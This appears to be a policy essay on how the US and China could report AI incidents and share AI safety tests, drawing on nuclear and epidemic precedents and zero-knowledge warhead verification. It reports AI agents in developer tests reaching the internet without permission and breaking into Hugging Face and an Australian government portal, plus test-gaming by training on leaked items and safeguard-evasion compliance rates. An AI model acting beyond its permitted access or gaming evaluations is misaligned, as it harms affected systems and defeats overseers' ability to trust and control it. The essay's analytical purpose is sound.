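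In 2024, Ruhl made a broader proposal that the United States and China discuss both civilian and military AI incidents on a new or existing hotline. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States needs to tell China that the drone's behaviour is unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system from a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure.

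Ruhl also suggested that governments could notify each other of major AI training runs and new military AI systems, as they do for missile launches. He noted that an American executive order then required companies to tell their own government about such training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Telling a rival about a training run would be riskier than announcing a missile launch, because the run's size roughly indicates how capable the resulting model will be. The notice would also be harder for the rival to verify.

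Kyle Chan at Brookings has proposed a hotline and a separate exchange about misuse. This would let leaders or duty officers discuss intent and containment while specialists handled prompts and model outputs, which need more protection.

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 may be much simpler than any of these. Yang (2026) writes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that by several accounts it amounts to an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, without a standing technical body. Either government could use such a line to give the other an assurance, but the two men would need experts to judge a technical report.

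A bilateral channel would also leave out most possible victims. The two incidents of 2026 involved an American company's agents and systems in the United States and Australia, so a US–China line would not have helped the Australian officials who needed the warning. Governments have tried to solve this problem for nuclear accidents and epidemics by promising to report to an international organisation.

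### Reporting rules for nuclear accidents and epidemics

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later. The member states of the World Health Organization adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, after China was slow to report the SARS epidemic.

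| | Nuclear convention, 1986 | Health regulations, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Events to report | Accidents with a radioactive release that crosses, or may cross, a border and could affect another state's safety | Certain diseases, and any event that meets at least two of four criteria: serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, or likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the government has assessed the event |
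| Receiver | States that the release may affect, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | WHO |
| Required facts | Time, place and type of accident, its cause where relevant to the release, the amount released, the weather and protective measures | Available details such as laboratory results, cases, deaths, the source of the risk and the measures taken |
| Confidentiality | The sender can give information in confidence | WHO generally withholds the report from other states until the danger reaches certain levels |

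The nuclear convention requires details of the release but not the reactor's full design. A neighbouring country needs to know how much radioactive material is coming and which way the wind is blowing. The sender has to give only the facts it has at the time, but must add to them later. A government could limit a notice about an AI agent in the same way, by describing where the agent went and what it did there but not how the developer built it.

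The convention lets governments choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would. An AI agreement would probably need a similar exception for armed forces to accept it, but the agreement would then be weakest for the accidents most likely to cause a military crisis.

A duty to report doesn't guarantee that a government will report. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in a 2019 study that it probably came from the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no government has accepted responsibility. The amounts over Europe were too small to endanger health, so a government could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

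The health regulations set a firmer deadline of 24 hours, but it starts only when a government has assessed the event. A separate rule calls on governments to assess urgent events within 48 hours. WHO can also ask a government to confirm news reports, and the government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January, according to WHO's timeline.

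Reporting quickly can also hurt a government. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A country that reports an AI accident might face demands to ban its companies' products. Rival governments could reduce this risk by keeping first notices confidential, though Australian officials could not realistically have promised to keep the Medicare breach from voters for long.

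Governments could adapt the four criteria of the health regulations for AI by asking whether an incident is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it affects another country, and whether that country might mistake it for an attack. An incident that met two of these criteria would require a notice. The Medicare breach would qualify despite its low impact, because it was unusual and affected a foreign government. However, governments might have to send many notices. By 18 September, officials in Canberra were already reading about six newly disclosed OpenAI incidents in other countries.

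### False notices and silence

A government could attack a rival's network and then send a notice claiming that its AI agents had malfunctioned. A rival that believed the notice might respond more slowly. How much a notice should reassure the rival depends partly on how often attackers would send one.

In an invented example, a country finds foreign AI agents in the computers that run its power grid. It estimates from past experience that 800 of 1,000 such cases would be accidents and 200 would be attacks. Governments send a notice after 90% of accidents, which makes 720 honest notices. Attackers send a false notice in 30% of cases, which makes 60. If a notice arrives, the chance of an attack is 60 in 780, or about 8%. If none arrives, 140 attacks and 80 accidents remain, so the chance of an attack is 140 in 220, or about 64%.

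| Assumption | Chance of an attack after a notice | Chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Notices follow 90% of accidents and 30% of attacks | 8% | 64% |
| Notices follow 90% of accidents and 90% of attacks | 20% | 20% |
| Notices follow 45% of accidents and 30% of attacks | 14% | 24% |

When attackers imitate honest governments perfectly, a notice is no evidence of intent. The last row assumes that companies often fail to tell their governments about accidents in time. Silence is then only weak evidence of guilt, and even an honest notice is less reassuring than it would be if companies reported on time.

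Governments could make a false notice less useful to an attacker by requiring the sender to help the receiver block the agents. The notice could list the network addresses the agents were using and give a time by which all activity would stop. An attacker that complied would lose its access. But this would not deter an attacker that had already copied what it wanted, and an honest sender might miss the deadline because it didn't have full control of its agents. The receiver should therefore keep defending its systems regardless of the notice.

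Under a rule like WHO's, a country that had detected an intrusion could ask about it and expect an acknowledgement within a fixed time. Even "We are investigating" would be more useful than no answer, though it wouldn't prove innocence, since an attacker could send the same reply. Beijing might also refuse to reply for political reasons, as it did when Austin called about the balloon, and if the channel were voluntary, the country asking would have no right to complain.

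The receiver can also miss a message by accident. OpenAI's e-mail to Australia waited about 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A round-the-clock office that received regular test messages would prevent this failure, but the officer on duty would still need authority to wake a minister.

### Intrusions by unknown agents

Between 16 and 20 July, the public knew that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not yet connected the intrusion to its own tests. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the US government could not have told the Chinese government whether an American developer was involved.

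One solution is to let the victim send the first message. It could report that AI agents had entered its systems from addresses in the other country and ask whether that government recognised them. The form would have to allow "unknown" as an answer to the question about intent. This gets the two sides talking days earlier, but the victim reveals that its systems are vulnerable and that it has detected the agents. If the agents are spies, they can then hide better or leave with what they have.

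Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the incident channel and deal with clearly hostile state operations elsewhere. That would help the two sides exchange facts without arguing about blame. In the first few hours, however, the two sides may not know whether an incident is an accident, a crime or a state operation, so they would probably have to use the channel for all three until they found out.

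Knowing which model an agent uses would not establish who was responsible for an attack. Yang reports that in September 2026 Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models. A criminal in a third country could carry out an attack by running a Chinese model on rented American computers, and neither government would be responsible. A notice that named the model too early might direct suspicion at the wrong country.

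### Flaws that nobody has repaired yet

OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia described the weakness its agent had found. The portal stayed online for more than five days afterwards, and anyone else who had read the e-mail during that time could have tried to exploit the weakness.

The problem is worse between rivals. If Washington told Beijing about a flaw in a product that both countries use, Chinese hackers could exploit it in the United States before everyone had installed a fix. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and American intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret so that they can use them. Each side therefore has reason to doubt that the other would use such information only for defence.

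The sender could tell the product's maker first and give the rival only enough information to protect itself, such as which system to disconnect, then send the technical details once a repair was available. OpenAI did something similar in July when it reported a flaw to the maker of the software its agents had exploited. It named the product publicly a week after its first announcement.

This works less well if the flaw is in a system the rival built for itself. No outside company can prepare a repair, so the rival needs the details immediately. A skilled attacker can learn where to look even from advice to disconnect a certain system. The sender also reveals that it knows of a way into the rival's network, and the rival may wonder how long the sender has known. In the Australian case, the sender had known for at least 29 days.

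### Companies that report late

The consultant Paul Triolo pointed out that the US and Chinese governments would need to require AI companies to report serious incidents in order to warn each other promptly. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped but argue that the two governments should start building their channel now because that will take time.

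Existing laws would have covered the two incidents poorly. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. New York's law allows 72 hours and does not take effect until January 2027. Neither state is responsible for telling foreign governments, so federal officials would still need a rule for passing the reports on to them.

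Deadlines also depend on what a company understands about its own systems. When OpenAI's security team opened its incident on 5 July, it could have reported an outage caused by agents, but not the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had not happened yet. A rule that covered early warnings, such as agents reaching the internet without permission, might have prompted a report in late May. But it would also require companies to disclose much more about their internal tests, and officials would have to pick out the few reports that mattered.

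A company that reports an accident also controls much of the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July. That period included the intrusion but not the warning signs in May or the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network. A rival government would have even less reason to trust an investigation whose limits the company had set, and giving that government's investigators wider access would expose the company's methods.

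In the Medicare case, a strict reporting law would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 24 hours of documenting it, Australia would have received the warning by about 13 August instead of 10 September. That would still have been nearly eight weeks after the agent entered the portal.

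## Sharing safety methods with a rival: nuclear locks and AI tests

Accident warnings help only after something has gone wrong, but a government can also help prevent a rival's accidents by sharing its own safety methods. It has reason to do so because a stolen warhead or a runaway AI agent in one country can do harm in another. But sharing a safety method may reveal information about the dangerous system it protects. The United States faced this problem with nuclear weapons in the 1960s and faces it again with tests of AI models.

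### How the locks worked and what Moscow learned

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs to arm, so a thief or a rogue officer who has the weapon but not the code can't use it. When a leader authorises an attack, commanders send the crew the code along with the order. Entering the code closes the circuit, and the crew can then arm the weapon.

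Some early versions used four-digit codes. At ten seconds per guess, someone could have tried all 10,000 combinations in about 28 hours, so the lock mainly gave guards time to recover the weapon. Later versions had longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong guesses.

The United States developed the locks largely because of its weapons in Europe. In 1960, visitors from Congress and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons assigned to NATO forces.

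The US government wanted Soviet leaders to know about the locks. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a speech at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Soviet officials could conclude that a rogue officer or an ally would find it hard to use an American weapon to start a war. They could also consider fitting similar locks to their own weapons, which would make Americans safer too.

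*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs for nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. It adds that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. The Americans kept secret the codes, the detailed circuits and the protections against tampering. Soviet engineers would have needed those details to defeat the lock on a stolen American bomb, but not to build a lock for a Soviet one.

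The Soviet Union later had its own locks. It is hard to say how much the American disclosure contributed, because Soviet leaders already kept their warheads under tight central control and had their own reasons to want locks. Washington also had no way to check how well the Soviet locks worked or whether Soviet forces used them properly. Even American use of the locks is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles in the 1970s was all zeros, which the US Air Force has denied.

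### Why later help was harder

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States shares nuclear safety technology with other countries. He used historical records and interviews with people involved to compare US dealings with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan after 2001. Washington had a reason to want each country's weapons secure, so that interest can't explain why it shared more with some than with others.

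Ding argues that simple technologies are easier to share. An engineer can often copy a simple device after hearing the general idea. A complex one requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by working with a system and can't fully write down. To pass it on, experts from both countries must work closely together, and detailed conversations may expose the design of the weapon. They therefore need enough experience with each other to know what they can safely discuss.

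| Country | Main technology at issue | Contact between weapons experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Simple locks | Little | The US described the idea |
| Russia, 1990s | Complex ways of securing warheads | Extensive | The US gave a lot of help, within limits |
| China, 1990s | Advanced locks | Recent and fragile | The US withheld the locks |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Advanced locks and other security measures | Little | The US gave other help but withheld its locks |

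By the 1990s American engineers had moved the locks deep inside the warhead, where a thief would have trouble reaching them, and had tied them closely to other components. An expert could still say that such a lock existed, but could not explain why nobody could bypass it without describing the parts around it.

Russia was the easier of the two rivals to help. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, visited its secret weapons laboratories in early 1992, and American and Russian scientists were soon working together on the security of nuclear material. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange unclassified information about the safety and security of warheads. The United States also supplied containers, protective blankets and safer railway cars for moving warheads.

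Russia also had secrets to protect. Its armed forces wanted American fences and sensors for their warhead storage sites but did not want Americans walking around the sites. The two sides argued for years about access and relied partly on photographs to show that the equipment was in place.

China had less to offer in return, so most of the information in an exchange would flow one way. Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes China as a latecomer eager to learn, and the United States as pre-eminent, when nuclear cooperation began after the political opening of the 1970s. American officials feared that explaining a modern lock would teach Chinese designers something about modern warheads.

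American and Chinese laboratories did cooperate on a less sensitive subject, the guarding and accounting of nuclear material, and demonstrated equipment together in Beijing in 1998. That work collapsed after a US congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. The two governments later resumed official contact and opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Competition has since derailed official contact again, according to NTI (2026), a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries met at the centre on 28–29 July 2026 for unofficial talks.

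A receiver may also distrust a finished device, as Pakistan did. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons but had not given it PALs. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. The Soviet Union did not have this worry in the 1960s, because it had only heard a description of the lock and could build its own.

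From the 1970s, the Americans used another method to limit what they revealed while helping France, an ally. French scientists explained their plans, and the Americans indicated whether the French were on the right track. Richard Ullman, who made the arrangement public in 1989, called it "negative guidance". With a rival, this would be riskier than it sounds, because the answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one possibility among more than a million.

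Four cases, all with the United States as the sharing country, aren't enough to show how much complexity matters. Russia in the 1990s was also friendlier than China and badly short of money, and the spying accusations of 1999 would probably have ended cooperation with China even on a simple device. But Ding's explanation fits the 1960s well, when the United States told the Soviet Union, its main enemy, about a nuclear safety device only weeks after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

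### Could safer weapons be more dangerous?

A leader who worries about theft or disobedience may keep warheads in a few guarded stores, away from the missiles. Locks could make the same leader willing to spread the warheads among many units and keep them ready to fire. A government that gives a rival better locks might therefore face more weapons that are ready to use.

In a hypothetical example, a country deploys 100 warheads, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of unauthorised use, so the total risk is about 1% a year. Locks cut the risk for each warhead by four-fifths, to 1 in 50,000. If the country then deploys 1,000 warheads, the total risk rises to about 2% a year.

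The objection has less force for the 1960s, because the United States had already stationed thousands of weapons in Europe before it fitted the locks. Still, the locks probably made it easier to keep the weapons there. The objection is more serious for states that have traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles, as China has.

Better AI tests could have a similar effect. A general who trusts the tests may send an autonomous system into the field sooner, or let it act with less supervision. But a test can also show that the system isn't ready, which gives the general a reason to wait.

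### What governments could exchange about AI tests

In November 2026, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing AI models. That could mean anything from a short list of principles to files that an engineer could run. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and some of its parts are much more sensitive than others.

| Item | Invented example | What it shows about the model | What it shows about the tester |
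|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of risk | "We test whether models can help make pathogens." | Almost nothing | Which dangers it takes seriously |
| Procedure | "Outside experts attack each model for three weeks before release." | Little | How thorough it is, and what it might miss |
| Questions | 500 tasks in breaking into practice networks | Little without the scores | What its experts know |
| Scores | "The model completed 60% of the tasks." | How capable it is | Whether it can measure the ability |
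| Elicitation methods | The prompts and tools that raised the score from 20% to 60% | How to get the most out of it | Its best techniques |

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers need it because a model that fails a plainly worded question may succeed with better instructions, extra software or more time. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers got much better results on many tasks by telling models to "think step by step". That instruction was useful both for testing models and for improving their performance. A rival that learned an unpublished technique of this kind could apply it to its own models the same day.

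The number of attempts a model gets at each task also affects its score. If a model has a 10% chance of completing each task in one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An American report of 65% and a Chinese report of 10% could therefore describe the same model. The two governments could avoid this confusion by saying how many attempts they allow, which reveals very little.

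Test questions are harder to share. Many tests of dangerous abilities include a program that marks each attempt. A developer can use the same tasks and program for training, by having a model try each task many times and adjusting it to make successful attempts more likely. A set of 500 tasks for measuring how well a model breaks into networks can thus also train it to break into them. A developer who doesn't train on the tasks directly can still use the score to see which changes to a model improve this ability.

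Test questions can also reveal what their writers know. A biologist testing whether a model could help make a weapon will ask about the steps that usually defeat amateurs. Anyone who reads the questions learns which steps those are.

The US government has dealt with this problem domestically. Its nuclear weapons agency can recognize dangerous questions about nuclear weapons but can't share its secrets with an AI company. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the agency instead gave it a list of warning signs, at a level of secrecy that allowed the company's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to write several hundred artificial conversations and build a filter, which caught about 95% of the harmful conversations without flagging any harmless ones. A list for Beijing would have to be much shorter.

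Sharing questions can also make a test useless. Suppose a test contains 200 dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and the model normally refuses 40% of such requests. If its developer obtains 60 of the test's requests and trains the model to refuse those 60, it will refuse all of them plus 40% of the other 140, or 116 in total. Its score rises to 58%, although it is no safer on requests outside the test. A government that shared its questions with a rival could no longer trust the rival's results on them.

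### Where to draw the line

In May 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed that the United States and China start their AI talks with how to test models for the most extreme risks. Cars have to pass crash tests before they go on sale, he writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), but tests for AI are new, mostly unstandardised and technically difficult. After a model's release, developers also update it and users discover new abilities.

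Singer suggests discussing how best to organise red teams, groups of people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. He says neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology, where the same facts can be used for both medicine and weapons. He also wants the US government to work with AI companies on what to say, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

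Of the items in the table above, Singer would share categories and procedures and withhold elicitation methods and the most sensitive questions. This division is sensible but will be hard to keep to in conversation. For example, an American expert could say that a red team needs a virologist and three weeks. If a Chinese colleague asked why two weeks wouldn't be enough, the true answer might be that the last team found a way past the safeguards on day sixteen. Officials would have to decide beforehand which follow-up questions their experts may answer.

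RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It uses the history of PALs to argue that the United States may again want, in its own interest, to make a competitor safer, and that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. But it suggests that avoiding technical subjects may be safer, and that the two sides could instead discuss how to manage risk or report incidents. However, incident reports are not always less sensitive than technical discussions.

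The US government has not said publicly which methods it would share and which it would withhold. The Straits Times reports that Bessent also told his New York audience he wanted a relationship with China based on "balance and reciprocity". Reciprocity would be difficult to arrange for AI tests, because if both sides handed over their best tests for hacking ability, the side with the weaker tests would learn more. Ten days after those remarks, following the Shenzhen summit, Bessent reported an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, according to the news site AsiaOne. Neither government is known to have given the other any tests by early December.

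### Comparing four areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical work on AI safety rivals could do together at an acceptable risk. Singer is one of the paper's 22 authors, so it isn't independent support for his proposal. They considered four dangers:

- The work might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It might help a rival catch up with the leader.
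- It might expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI attack could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers need to know how the grid is protected.
- It might give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a back door, a secret way in, in shared software.

They then rated four areas of work against each danger.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do harm |
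|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

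Protocols are the best suited to sharing because writing them mostly means recording what both sides already know. The main worry is political, since governments and companies have sometimes used international standard-setting to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues, however, regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

Verification also looks suitable for cooperation, since the two sides can agree in advance which facts to check. But engineers who develop a checking device together may have to discuss the chips it will run on, and a dishonest partner could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

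Evaluations are riskier to share, mainly because they can reveal elicitation methods and specialist knowledge. The risk depends on what is being tested, though. Testing whether a model spreads false or biased content, for example, requires no knowledge of weapons. Rivals could also study why test results are unreliable, or test the systems that monitor a model instead of the model itself.

Bessent's phrase "best practices for evaluating and testing" could fit either of two rows in the table. It could mean that officials exchange written procedures, which falls under protocols, the safest area in the table. It could also mean that engineers run tests together, which falls under evaluations and may require access to each other's models.

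The ratings are judgements, and the researchers did not measure how often such leaks happen. They also looked only at the risks and left the benefits for later work, which matters because the safest subjects may be the least useful. If two governments write down only what both already know, they give nothing away, but neither learns to run a test it couldn't run before.

### Joint tests by friendly governments

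Governments that trust each other have already tested models together. In November 2024, a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced AI, held its first meeting in San Francisco. The founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore. China wasn't a founding member. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

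Its first three exercises became steadily more ambitious:

| Exercise | What the members tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, on general knowledge, invented facts and several languages | Testers have to agree on many small settings before they can compare scores |
| Early 2025 | Two open models in ten languages, on subjects such as privacy, crime and resistance to tricks that get around safeguards | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and AI programs that marked the answers needed human checks |
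| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Results depended on choices such as how many attempts an agent had |

In the first exercise, the institutes ran the tests with Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, software that the two countries had published. The models' weights were public too, so no member had to give another access to a secret model. The members had also chosen subjects that required little dangerous knowledge. Although they were on friendly terms, they started with tests that a rival could have read without much harm.

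The language results suggest that China and the United States could usefully exchange reports of languages in which a model's safeguards fail. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in Mandarin, or the reverse. Chinese testers are better placed to find the failures in Mandarin, and they could report a failure without revealing the wording that caused it.

The American and British institutes went further with each other, publishing a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024 that they had carried out before its release. The model solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. The difference was only four challenges, but the institutes had stated directly what a new model could do. Britain and the United States have shared intelligence since the Second World War, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what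 Washington would share with Beijing.

Competing companies have also tested each other's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's released models. Neither had to hand over its model weights. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can usually record the questions testers send, so this arrangement protects the model better than it protects the test.

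The arrangement would be lopsided for the United States and China. American officials can download many of the best Chinese models and test them privately. Chinese officials who wanted to test a leading American model would usually have to send their questions to the company that runs it, and several of those companies don't offer their services in China.

The US government has used this advantage. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a test of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The results could have helped DeepSeek's engineers, but the Commerce Department presented them as a reason to avoid Chinese AI. Chinese officials may reasonably expect that any weakness they admit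 in an exchange will appear in a similar announcement.

### What Chinese laboratories publish

Some Chinese researchers publish tests for extreme risks without any agreement between governments. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, released a study of Chinese and foreign models. It covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception by the model, and whether models could copy themselves, carry out AI research without control or conspire with other models.

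The researchers sorted the results into three zones. Green means ordinary precautions are enough, yellow calls for stronger safeguards, and red means developers should suspend their work or the model's release. No model was in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading people, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most belonged there for biological and chemical risks too. All were in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Models have become much more capable since then, so the results are now useful mainly as evidence of what the laboratory was willing to publish.

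Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the laboratory's results similar to his own company's. Anthropic has no obvious reason to flatter a Chinese institute, which makes Clark's comment more credible. The similarity suggests that researchers in both countries already look for many of the same dangers, and that governments could discuss those dangers without revealing much.

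However, some of the question sets the laboratory used were already public, so it risked little by publishing its scores. Large Chinese companies have generally published less about such tests than the leading American developers have.

### Why a test is harder to share than a lock

McNaughton could pass on most of what was useful about PALs in a few sentences. Soviet engineers knew how their own warheads worked and how to build a switch, so they needed only the idea. A few sentences about AI tests would achieve much less, because Chinese developers already know to check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. They may lack a set of questions that distinguishes a model that can help from one that only sounds as if it can, and those questions are dangerous to share.

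The lock also had nothing to do with making bombs more powerful, so an engineer could learn all about the early version without learning how to improve a warhead. A good test of a model's hacking ability, by contrast, has to contain realistic hacking problems. Tests of a model's refusals are closer to locks because they check whether a barrier holds, though a list of requests that got past it would help an attacker.

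Leaders have different reasons to want nuclear locks and AI tests. Khrushchev had nothing to gain from a Soviet officer who could fire a nuclear weapon without permission. An AI test can produce a result that the model's owner doesn't want, such as that the release of a profitable model should be delayed by six months. A rival may accept the test and ignore the result, in which case the country that shared the test has taken a risk for nothing.

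American officials could still follow the 1960s example by explaining how to build a test and letting China write its own questions. They might describe how many experts to involve, how to choose tasks of different difficulty, how many attempts to allow and how to check an automatic marker against human judgement. Chinese testers would then know what was in their test and need not worry that the Americans had designed it to make Chinese models look bad. The Americans would have to accept results from a test they had never seen, unless cryptography can let them check the results without seeing the questions.

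## Proving a claim without showing the data behind it

Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A Chinese laboratory could in principle use this method, called a zero-knowledge proof, to show that its model had passed a safety test without showing anyone the model or the questions. Physicists have adapted the idea to nuclear warheads, where an inspector needs to know that a warhead is real but its owner can't let anyone see how it works.

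Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the principle with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags that hold the same number of marbles, say 30 each, and she wants to prove to Bob that the numbers match without telling him what the number is.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same number of marbles in both buckets of a pair, but chooses that number at random and keeps it secret.
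2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. Every pair matches, so the tenth probably does too.
3. Alice empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, which already held 612 marbles each.
4. Bob counts 642 in both buckets. He now knows that the bags were equal, but he can't work out that they held 30, because he never saw the 612.

If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference between the bags, Bob would have had a nine in ten chance of counting that pair and catching her. They can repeat the procedure until he is satisfied.

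### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Existing nuclear treaties have mostly counted missiles and bombers. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves would need a way to tell real ones from fakes, since a country could otherwise dismantle fakes and keep its weapons. Radiation measurements can distinguish them, but they also reveal the design. Engineers have therefore proposed information barriers, which are computers that take the measurement and show the inspector only a green or red light. The inspector still has to worry that the owner has rigged the computer, and the owner that it secretly stores the data.

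*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), which Glaser, Barak and Goldston published in Nature, describes a way to check a warhead without recording the secret measurement. A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at an array of detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. Dense or thick parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of its inside.

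To hide the picture, the owner secretly gives each detector just enough bubbles beforehand for a genuine warhead to bring the total to an agreed number. The Nature simulations used 5,000, according to Glaser (2015). If a genuine warhead would add 3,000 bubbles to one detector and 1,800 to another, the owner preloads them with 2,000 and 3,200 respectively. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 5,000.

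The readings vary by chance and follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average. For an average of 5,000, the standard deviation is about 71, so roughly 95% of readings should fall between 4,860 and 5,140. A substitute that adds only 2,400 bubbles to the preload of 2,000 gives a reading of 4,400, which is about eight standard deviations too low and would almost never occur by chance.

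Subtler fakes take more detectors to catch. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated a test object with lead in place of its tungsten rings. With 60 to 65 detectors, a simple statistical test missed fewer than 1% of the fakes, while wrongly flagging 5% of valid objects for retesting.

The inspector learns nothing about the design from a match because she knew the result in advance. She could have produced equally convincing readings on her own by drawing random numbers with an average of 5,000.

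This holds only if the preload also varies by chance. If the owner put exactly 2,000 bubbles in the detector every time, only the warhead's 3,000 would vary, and the standard deviation would be 55 instead of 71. From a few hundred readings at that position, the inspector could estimate the warhead's 3,000 to within about a tenth. The protocol therefore requires a preload with Poisson noise. The variances of the preload and the warhead's contribution then add up to 5,000 at every position, whatever the warhead contributes.

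The owner could still try to cheat by preparing detectors to suit a fake:

| Preload | Item inspected | Bubbles it adds | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Genuine warhead | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | Fake | 2,400 | 4,400 |
| 2,600 | Fake | 2,400 | 5,000 |
| 2,600 | Genuine warhead | 3,000 | 5,600 |

To prevent this, the inspector compares each item with a reference warhead and chooses at the last moment which set of detectors to use on each. An owner who has rigged one set has a 1 in 2 chance of going undetected in the first round, and a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected through five rounds.

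### What the warhead tests left unsolved

The inspector learns only that the items match the reference. If the reference is a fake, the items could all be copies of the same fake, or even empty containers. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), a panel of mostly Sandia weapons-laboratory staff found no way to rule this out. The inspectors could take the reference from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to deploy many fakes. The panel suggested choosing several at random from a missile field and comparing them with each other.

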